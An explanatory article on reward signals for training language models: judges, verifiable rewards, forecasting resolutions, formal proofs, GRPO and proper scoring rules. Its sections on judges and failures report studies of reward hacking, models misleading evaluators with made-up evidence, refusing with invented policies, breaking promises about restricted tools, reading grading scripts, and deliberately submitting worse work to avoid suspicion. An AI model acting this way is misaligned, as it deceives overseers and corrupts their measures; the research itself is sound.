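# Future events and formal proofs as ground truth for training language models

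## How language models are trained by reward, and where the reward comes from

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. Developers turn the model into a useful assistant largely by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. For many tasks, the score comes from a judge, which is a person or another model that reads and rates the answer. The score can also come from future events, which show whether a prediction was right, or from formal proofs, which a small program can check line by line. In both cases, the score doesn't depend on a reader's opinion of the answer.

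### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Training begins with pretraining, in which an optimization procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a web page, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Developers therefore add a second phase, post-training. This order still holds in Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, which describes pretraining on web pages, other datasets and text from other models, followed by post-training to make the model behave as an assistant.

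Reinforcement learning is a central method of post-training. The model is given a question and produces several answers, which differ because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Each answer is then given a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure changes the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines the goal as maximizing expected reward, which is the average reward over the training questions and the answers the model would give to them.

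Training by reward doesn't require anyone to write out a perfect answer, which is a large advantage when nobody knows one. The drawback is that the feedback carries little information. An answer may run to thousands of tokens and earn a single number at the end, and Levy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* that this number doesn't show which tokens contributed to it.

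### Three sources of the number

The first source of reward is human judgment. For the InstructGPT models of 2022, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the model to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than 40 people can supply, so the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that predicts which of two answers the contractors would prefer. The reward model then scored new answers in their place. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains that people assign marks inconsistently, and that asking them which of two answers is better avoids this problem.

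The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, worked very well. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of one group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves. According to Anthropic, paid workers still supply such preferences for current models.

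A language model can also replace the human judge. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model to choose the less harmful of two responses. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a model to judge helpfulness too when it trained the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It built its reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. The developers ran each comparison four times with the order of the answers shuffled, because a model's choice can depend on which answer comes first. They also matched the preferred and rejected answers for length, since judges can favor longer ones.

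Many judge models now work from a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues describe the usual calculation in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the sum of those criteria's weights divided by the sum of all the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for advising urgent care and 3 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted, and takes off 4 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that advises urgent care and recommends an unsafe dose earns (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125. The rubric makes the grading more explicit, but a model still has to read the answer and decide whether the dose was unsafe.

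The third source of reward is a program. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, the model can put its final answer in a marked place, and a few lines of code can compare it with the expected number. For programming tasks, the code can run the model's program on a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced this as a training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *G3PO* (2026) describes a general shift in post-training toward it. The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained using only rewards from programs, given for correct answers and for following a required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

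Replacing a judge with a program changes what is hard about training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, the main problem with human feedback is estimating what people really prefer from noisy judgments, while the main problem with a program is finding any answer that earns a reward, since its verdicts have little noise but successes may be rare. Programs can also grade only some tasks. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), programs could grade mathematics, multiple choice and correct formatting, but the developers had to train a judge model for open-ended helpfulness. DeepSeek also used both kinds of reward for DeepSeek-R1. In the last stage of training, it used the judge-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, where the score rises without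 the answers getting better.

Papers in this field often use "verifier" for whatever produces the reward, whether that is a program that compares two numbers or a language model that scores an essay. A language model used this way is a judge, even when it is called a verifier.

### The GRPO step

Once each answer has a reward, an algorithm uses the rewards to update the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a very common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same question with one another.

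Take a group of four answers to one arithmetic problem. The first is right and the others are wrong, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the group's mean is 0.25. GRPO gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = reward − group mean

The right answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answer and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages, with limits on how much a single step can change the model.

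The same subtraction works on a judge's graded scores. If four essays score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the mean is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.3, +0.1, 0 and −0.4. The third essay has no effect on the model, although the same 0.6 would have had a positive advantage in a weaker group. Commonly, all the answers in a group get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated from recorded success rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all right or all wrong.

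Groups are usually larger than four. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. In Levy's example, a group for a hard problem might contain 31 wrong answers and one right one, and the training step then strongly reinforces the reasoning that led to the right one. Using the group mean to estimate the expected reward also saves memory, because the older algorithm, PPO, relied on a second network for this estimate, typically one about as large as the model itself.

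Some versions of GRPO, including the original, also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed leaving out this division, a choice that matters for forecasting.

GRPO can use numerical rewards from any source. In *DeepSeekMath* they came from a reward model, and for DeepSeek-R1-Zero they came from a program. GRPO trains a model toward whatever earns a higher reward, so what the model learns depends on what the reward measures.

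### A forecasting question

A forecasting question asks about something still undecided, and is precise enough to be settled later. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on such outcomes. One question they kept for testing was "Will the highest temperature in London be between 37-38°F on February 16?"

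Besides the sentence itself, a forecasting question needs a deadline, in this case the end of February 16, and resolution rules that state in advance what evidence will count. Because London has many thermometers, the rules have to name a weather station or a publisher of readings. They should also cover awkward cases, such as a high of 38.4 degrees or a station that stops reporting at noon. After the deadline, a resolver (a person, a platform or a model) reads the evidence, applies the rules and declares the outcome. Forecasters call this the question's resolution. Some questions resolve before their deadline. For example, a release in March settles the question of whether a company will release a product by June.

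Turtel and colleagues recorded when each question opened, when it was due to close, and when and how it resolved. They then picked a random date between opening and closing and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model had to answer with a probability, such as 0.2, and a scoring rule computed the reward from that probability and the outcome.

Someone who sets a mathematics problem usually knows the answer already, but nobody knew the answer to the London question when it was written. In Levy's terms, a forecasting question may have no ground truth when the model makes its prediction, but it will have one later.

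### A formal proof

Mathematicians normally write proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and other mathematicians read them and decide whether they are convinced. This can take a long time and does not always end in agreement. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, mention the controversy over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory.

A formal proof is written in an artificial language with a strict grammar, and each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of inference rules. For example, one rule lets a proof move from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A program can check a use of this rule by matching symbols, regardless of what A and B mean.

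Software for writing and checking formal proofs is called a proof assistant, and Lean is the one that appears most often in work on language models. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with the theorem that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. The file defines the natural numbers and addition, then states and proves the theorem, and Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statement. The training reward is 1 if the proof assistant accepts the proof and 0 if it does not.

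Comparing a model's final answer with the correct one does not catch bad reasoning that reaches the right number. Much of advanced mathematics also has no final number to compare. Yang and colleagues observe that almost all AIME problems have numerical solutions, while none of the Millennium Prize Problems do.

### What counts as ground truth

Researchers often use "ground truth" for whatever they are measuring against. In the narrower sense that matters for events and proofs, a reward is a ground-truth signal if something other than anyone's opinion of the answer determines it. One test is whether the reward would stay the same if the answer were worded more persuasively. If the temperature in London peaked at 45°F, a forecast that gave a probability of 0.9 to a different high earns the same poor score with or without a brilliant explanation. Likewise, a proof with an invalid step fails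 even if its commentary is elegant.

Consensus is not ground truth, even when it is very accurate. Levy considered using either the outcome of a forecasting question or the true probability of the event as ground truth, and objected that a single outcome is partly luck. A forecaster who gives a fair die a 1/6 chance of landing on six is exactly right but will look wrong whenever a six comes up. Since the true probability is usually unknowable, Levy trained on current Polymarket prices instead and reported better learning from them than from outcomes. This is a good argument for prices, and the market was also more accurate than any of the models that Turtel and colleagues tested. But a price is the pooled opinion of the people betting, so when they share a mistake, a model trained on prices earns more reward for repeating it than for giving a more accurate forecast.

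A benchmark's answer key is harder to classify as ground truth. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the answers in its key "ground-truth answers", and they resemble ground truth in one respect, because no wording will make the program accept 41 when the key has 42. But somebody had to write the key. If an entry is wrong, the program will penalize the correct answer every time, and training will push the model toward the error. Tests for computer code have a similar limit, since they check only what somebody thought to test. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards therefore includes some rewards that aren't ground truth. A program always assigns the reward, but it may be applying a person's earlier judgment.

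A judge's verdict is not ground truth, even when the judge is confident or nearly always right. Plesner and colleagues measured cheap judge models against three of the strongest models available to them, which they call "golden" verifiers. Two human experts checked 50 verdicts by one of these, Claude Opus 4.6, and found no mistakes. The researchers still distinguish the golden verifiers from an "oracle" that would return the true verdict on every criterion, which they describe as unattainable. The golden verifiers also graded the models at the end of training, so the final scores would not reveal an error that all three shared. Plesner and colleagues averaged over the three, which come from different companies, to reduce their dependence on any one of them, but they acknowledge that the three may still share biases.

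## The argument for rewards that cannot be argued with

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on using AI to improve what people know and believe, points out that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. A judge's score measures persuasion. The argument for training on events and proofs instead goes roughly like this:

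1. A persuasive wrong answer can satisfy a judge.
2. Training hard against a judge finds such answers.
3. An event or a proof checker does not respond to rhetoric.
4. So training against events or proof checkers rewards being right.

Experiments support the two claims about judges, although judges can be more reliable than the argument suggests. The conclusion is too strong, because a reward can fail even when there is no judge to persuade.

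### Wrong answers that satisfy a judge

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with human judges, which used models that are small by current standards. A model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question about it and two possible answers, and had to pick one answer and argue for it. During training, its reward came from a reward model that imitated human ratings. Afterward, 35 paid evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct.

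After training, the evaluators approved 6.0 percentage points more of the model's answers, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of the original answers and 65.1% of the new ones. A second reward model, built from the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, produced a similar rise, from 46.7% to 70.2%. The original model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, while the trained model stuck to its choice and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The evaluators had only three minutes to judge a long passage, so the result is about hurried judges, though Wen and colleagues observe that people who rate chatbots online may spend only a minute.

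Language models can be fooled by much less. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was replying with openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge rewarded these replies even though it had been given the correct answer. The researchers then tested ten empty replies on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. Llama 3 70B accepted them 81% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. On one set of high-school mathematics problems, Claude 4 Sonnet marked a single blank space as correct 58% of the time.

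### What training does with them

GRPO makes the same update whether an answer deserved its score or the judge made a mistake, so if the judge reliably overrates a certain kind of answer, the model can learn to produce it.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model with 4 billion parameters judge its own solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct, according to an answer key the judge never saw, stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not widen, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. Training on the model's own judgments also made its wrong answers more convincing to judges that had played no part in it. A panel of three models from different companies,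 which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before this training and 55% after it.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning. A little algebra shows why this matters. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects, the judge overestimates the model's accuracy by

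gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap can be at most 1 − a. When 20% of answers are right, a judge can overstate accuracy by up to 80 points, and Zhou measured a gap of about 74. When the model was allowed to reason and got 84% right, the limit was 16 points and the measured gap was 9. A judge therefore has the most room to overstate accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran GRPO on similar problems with separate judges, using 12 model-judge pairings. No pairing gained more than 4 points of accuracy on new problems, but the judges' acceptance rates rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded them. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly everything. With the same model, the strongest judge's acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%. Wang also trained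 both models on the true answers. The larger one gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain, so its lack of progress can't be due only to the judges.

One of the answers that fooled Wang's strongest judge was about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out these numbers correctly but then wrote that they add up to 31 instead of 41. The answer is persuasive only because it looks like a correct solution. It contains no rhetoric, but a judge that relies on appearance will still accept it.

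These were small models doing school arithmetic. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary requests, which have no answer key. They trained several judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a larger OpenAI model, and then used gpt-oss-120b to check the models trained against those judges. Some judges scored immediately. Models trained against them earned rising scores from their own judge but falling scores from gpt-oss-120b, which exposed the problem. Other judges reasoned before scoring, and models trained against these also earned rising scores from gpt-oss-120b.

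When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that the model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. Better judges had led the model to this trick, which even stronger judges missed. An 8-billion-parameter model using it won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

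### Models that side with the grader

Training may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

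Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and faced a coding task that it could finish only with that tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of what the model had learned about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

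This finding bears on the claim that ground-truth signals reward being right, as well as on the case against judges. The grader in the invented documents is a program that grades code, of the kind used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and a model can learn to care about what a program rewards just as it can learn to care about what a reader likes.

### Judges that hold up

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, give the best evidence that a judge can replace an answer key. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". For some models, they graded answers with an answer key. For others, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger model, judged the answers without a key. On new questions, the models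 trained with Sonnet did better than those trained with the answer key in four of six comparisons and slightly worse in the other two.

Weaker judges had a problem unrelated to persuasion. A judge with 9 billion parameters was too lenient at first, so Yue and Vance made it stricter until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. At that setting, it rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. One model trained on its verdicts then answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model still gave the right capital for 94% of them.

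Some of these failures can be fixed. Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge with 20,000 extra examples, each an answer cut down to its first sentence and labeled wrong. The new judge almost never accepted an empty reply, and it agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. A model judge can also be more accurate than a program that cannot be persuaded. On a benchmark of answers graded by people, o1 reached the right verdict 95.7% of the time, against 67.0% for a program that compares mathematical answers by rule.

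Zhou's most effective repair was to make the judge commit to its own answer first. The judge then accepted 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to rework the problem while looking at the proposed answer. The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, since it will still accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake.

Other researchers have changed the training around the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, a second criticizes it and the first replies before the judge decides. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes a judge trained alongside the model to tell the model's answers from reference answers. On tasks with hidden answer keys, this matched or beat training directly on the keys. But this judge rewards resemblance to good answers, and the method also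 produced grant proposals that fooled human experts more often than leading models' proposals did.

So training against a judge doesn't always go wrong, but it tends to when the judge is weak, when most of the model's answers are wrong, or when nobody has trained the judge on the tricks it will meet. It is hard to know whether any of these conditions holds. Zhou, Wang, and Yue and Vance could tell a good judge from a fooled one because they had held back an answer key. Liu and colleagues had no key, and they discovered that their strongest automatic check had been fooled by reading the model's outputs themselves.

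### Why an event cannot be talked round

A resolver can be a language model without acting as a judge. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the resolver. The model making the forecast sees only news published up to a cutoff date. The resolver reads what was published later and never sees the forecast or the reasoning behind it. A judge would reread the information the forecaster already had, along with the forecaster's answer, and form another opinion. Turtel and colleagues call the difference between what the forecaster and the resolver can see an information gap.

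The resolver can't be persuaded because it doesn't read the forecaster's answer. It is usually right because it has later evidence, which makes its task much easier than the forecaster's. For example, anyone can look up yesterday's high temperature in London. Zhou's judge commits to its own answer before using the proposed one, which gives it much of the same protection against persuasion. But it has no later evidence, so it can't be relied on for a question it couldn't have answered itself.

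Turtel and colleagues argue that the resolver's mistakes add noise to the training but give the model nothing to exploit. This is true of random mistakes. But a resolver might regularly treat a merger as complete when the companies have only announced it. A model trained on many such questions would earn more reward by forecasting announcements instead of completions, and it could learn this without ever communicating with the resolver. Yue and Vance's experiments suggest that the danger is real. The effect of a judge wrongly accepting single answers hardly carried over to new questions, but the effect of its doubts about a whole category did. Their experiments used judges, so applying the result to resolvers is an inference. Turtel and colleagues throw out questions that the resolver can't settle with high confidence, but this leaves its confident mistakes in the training data.

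Persuasive wording doesn't affect a proof checker's result either, but for a different reason. The checker reads every line of the proof and has no evidence that the model lacked, but it only applies fixed rules. It would reject the claim that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 however well the rest of the solution was written.

### What can still go wrong

Removing the judge removes the reward for persuasion. Besides the controls that Zhou and Wang ran, Wen and colleagues repeated their own experiment with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy went up, and the evaluators' tendency to accept wrong answers rose much less than in the original experiment.

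Rewarding a model for true answers does not necessarily teach it much. Yue and Vance estimate that the knowledge in their answer key accounted for only about one corrected answer per hundred new questions. Their runs were short, but the explanation is general: a reward can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. They could do nearly as well without the key, by rewarding the model for the answer given in most of its samples from before training.

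Future events and formal proofs stop a model from earning reward by persuading the judge, but a reward can still go wrong in at least three other ways. The model can tamper with the scoring system, exploit a badly written question or be right by luck.

Tampering is possible because every score passes through ordinary software. A proof checker is a program, and a resolved outcome is an entry in a file. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 looked for or read the grading script in up to a third of runs on some tests. They also cite Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. OpenAI says some of its agents reached private grading code in July 2026.

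A model that tampers with its score has an incorrect reward, which the developers could in principle detect and fix. The tendency to side with the grader could remain even after that fix. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the o3 study, that even with a perfect grader, a model could go wrong when nothing is grading it. A model might forecast carefully because forecasts get scored, but answer carelessly when it expects nobody to check.

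Badly written questions cause trouble even when the scoring works as designed. In the second half of the study by Wen and colleagues, on programming, no judge gave the reward. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this rule to imitate people, who mostly check code with a few simple tests. The trained model learned to write tangled programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. One of them passed 26.8% of all the tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. Yet the tangled program passed every test that the human evaluator wrote, and the original model's program failed the first one. Across the experiment, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

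Forecasting questions can have the same fault. If a question asks whether two governments will announce a ceasefire by June, a model is rewarded for predicting the announcement, which may be a poor guide to whether the fighting stops. A proof can likewise establish a formal statement that differs from the theorem someone had in mind. In both cases the reward is accurate, but it is based on the question or statement as written rather than the one intended.

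Luck mostly affects the rewards for forecasts. Suppose an event had a 30% chance of happening and then happened. If the model's sampled forecasts included 0.3 and 0.9, training will favor 0.9, although 0.3 was the better forecast. Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't help, because every forecast in the group is scored against the same outcome. A forecast can also be right for bad reasons, and the reward won't reflect that. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct choices in the reading task, the model's choices improved but its explanations did not, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. Formal proofs are safer in this respect because the proof checker verifies the reasoning itself. For forecasts, the remedy is to train on many questions so that lucky and unlucky outcomes even out. That works only if stating the true probability earns the best average reward under the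 scoring rule.

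## How a resolved forecast becomes a reward

A scoring rule is proper if stating the probability you believe gives you the best expected score. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives you a worse expected score.

### Scoring a probability

Glenn Brier published the best-known rule in a weather journal in 1950. If p is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), then

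Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecast of 0.8 gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the training reward is the negative of the score.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 0.8 scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, if the event happens, and ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it doesn't. Log scores are never positive, and higher is better.

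It takes three lines to prove that the Brier score is proper. Suppose the event's true chance is q. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it doesn't happen and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The other term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the true chance is the only best forecast. The log score is also strictly proper, because the slope of its expected value, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it.

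Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the gap between p and y, without squaring. For an event with a 70% chance, the honest forecast of 0.7 would have an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 would average 0.30. A model trained on this score would learn to forecast 0 or 1 even when the outcome is uncertain.

The "true chance" in the proof depends on what the forecaster knows. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's shortfall into two gaps. The information gap is what the model loses by reading only some of the evidence published by the forecast date. The reporting gap is what it loses by stating a different probability from the one supported by what it read. A proper score penalizes both, so the same reward can train the model to search better if it does its own searching.

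Any two strictly proper scoring rules give the highest expected reward to the same forecast, but they can change a model's forecasts in different ways during training. Suppose a model's three sampled forecasts are 0.1%, 10% and 50%, and the event happens. The Brier rewards are −0.998, −0.81 and −0.25. The 10% forecast scores below the group's mean, so GRPO makes it less likely. With log rewards of −6.9, −2.3 and −0.7, GRPO makes the 10% forecast more likely, because the 0.1% forecast lowers the mean enough to put the 10% forecast above it.

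In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions, using a different strictly proper rule for each copy. On 965 new questions, the Brier-trained copy had an average Brier score of 0.1648 and the log-trained copy 0.1653. The researchers also measured calibration error by sorting forecasts into ten bins by probability and averaging the gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. The log-trained copy had a lower calibration error than the Brier-trained copy, 0.043 compared with 0.057. A copy trained with a rule that gives most weight to forecasts near 50% had an error of 0.095, not much below the untrained model's 0.110. Repeated runs with the Brier and log rules showed that small differences in overall score depended partly on the random seed, so the experiment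 gives little reason to prefer one of these two rules.

The Brier score may have a practical advantage over the log score. The forecasting company Mantic found that it made training more stable, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, and suggested that this is because the Brier score can't exceed 1. The log score has no such limit, so if a model gives an event a probability of 0 and the event happens, the reward is minus infinity. Researchers therefore clip forecasts, typically to between 0.001 and 0.999, which makes the worst possible reward about −6.9. Clipping makes the score slightly less proper, because a forecast of 0 then gets the same reward as a forecast of 0.001.

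### From a news archive to a training step

In *Future-as-Label*, published in January 2026, Turtel and colleagues made forecasting exercises from old news. They started with English-language articles from newspapers, wire services and financial sites, and discarded any without a clear publication time, since a misdated article could reveal an outcome. For each training example, they set a cutoff date and used only articles published by then to generate a yes-or-no question about something that should be settled later. The resolver, which stays fixed during training, then recorded what happened.

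The events had all resolved before training began, so the researchers didn't have to wait for the outcomes. They used events that resolved after the knowledge cutoff of the model, Qwen3-32B, so that it couldn't have memorized the outcomes in pretraining. The training set had 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025.

The later comparison of scoring rules used the same procedure. In one question, the model must predict, as of December 3, 2025, whether representatives of Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire agreement before March 1, 2026. The rules require a written agreement and exclude informal understandings and one-sided pauses in the fighting. The model also receives summaries of ten recent articles. In one, Donald Trump says that only a few points of disagreement remain. In another, Vladimir Putin says that Russia will stop fighting only if Ukraine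 withdraws from certain territory. The instructions tell the model to treat predictions in the articles as evidence, not as fact.

In *Future-as-Label*, the model answers each question four times, each time giving some reasoning and a final probability. Suppose its forecasts for the ceasefire are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The table gives each forecast's log score and advantage.

| Forecast | Reward if no ceasefire | Advantage | Reward if ceasefire | Advantage |
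|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −3.91 | −1.31 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.08 | −3.00 | −0.39 |
| 0.10 | −0.11 | +0.03 | −2.30 | +0.30 |
| 0.30 | −0.36 | −0.22 | −1.20 | +1.40 |

If there is no ceasefire, training makes the three lower forecasts somewhat more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them. If there is a ceasefire, it favors the two higher forecasts, and the advantages are several times larger. This difference in size discourages the model from giving unlikely events too low a probability. A model that always forecasts 0.02 will usually be rewarded, but it will be penalized heavily when the event does happen.

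To check this, suppose the true chance of a ceasefire is 5%. The forecast of 0.05 then has the highest advantage averaged over the two outcomes, at 0.058, while the forecast of 0.02 has 0.042.

### Why dividing by the standard deviation breaks the score

Turtel and colleagues used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. The division keeps updates from different questions at a similar size. It is fairly harmless for a mathematics problem, because a right answer is always right and dividing the whole group by one positive number changes the size of the update but not which answers it favors. Rewards for forecasts depend on chance, so their standard deviation does too.

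Suppose the true chance of an event is 70% and the group holds two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.9. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01 if the event happens, and 0.36 and 0.81 if it doesn't. The expected scores are

for 0.6: 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22

for 0.9: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model samples two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.9. Their expected Brier scores are 0.22 and 0.25, and lower is better, so 0.6 is the better forecast. Subtracting each score from the mean of the two gives that forecast's advantage, and this preserves the ranking on average. The 0.9 forecast gets an advantage of +0.075 if the event happens and −0.225 if it doesn't. Its average advantage is 0.7 × 0.075 − 0.3 × 0.225 = −0.015, so training slowly moves the model away from 0.9.

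The standard deviation of the two rewards is 0.075 if the event happens and 0.225 if it doesn't. Dividing by it gives the 0.9 forecast an advantage of +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. The event happens 70% of the time, so the average advantage is +0.4, and training now favors the worse forecast. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that division in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so the model learns which forecast was closer but not by how much.

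Larger groups keep more information but have the same problem. In the ceasefire example, the standard deviation is about 0.13 without a ceasefire and 0.99 with one. Dividing by these numbers makes the rare ceasefire, when low forecasts score badly, count for about as much as an ordinary non-event. If the true chance is 5%, the forecast of 0.02 has an average advantage of 0.75, compared with only 0.57 for the honest forecast of 0.05.

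Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out the general case. Let r₁ and r₀ be a forecast's rewards if the event does and doesn't happen, μ₁ and μ₀ the average rewards of the model's forecasts in each case, and σ₁ and σ₀ the typical standard deviations. For large groups, the expected advantage after division is approximately

q(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − q)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀

This formula would give the correct expected advantage without the two σ's. When a model's forecasts cluster above 50%, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, so the formula shrinks the penalty for confident, wrong forecasts.

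Ye and colleagues express the same result as a false target. After division, training behaves as if the chance of each outcome were its true chance divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, rescaled so that the chances add up to 1. In the example with 0.6 and 0.9, the false target is 0.875 instead of 0.7. The target also moves as the model learns. With Brier rewards, forecasts tightly clustered around the correct 0.7 give a target of about 0.84. Once the forecasts cluster around 0.84, the target is about 0.93, and it keeps rising toward certainty.

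Bereket and Leskovec saw this happen in a simple experiment. They made 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden probability of a yes, and trained a minimal model to output a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. With the division, the model learned to output 0.99 for every category above 50% and 0.01 for every category below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on results from real laboratory experiments to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

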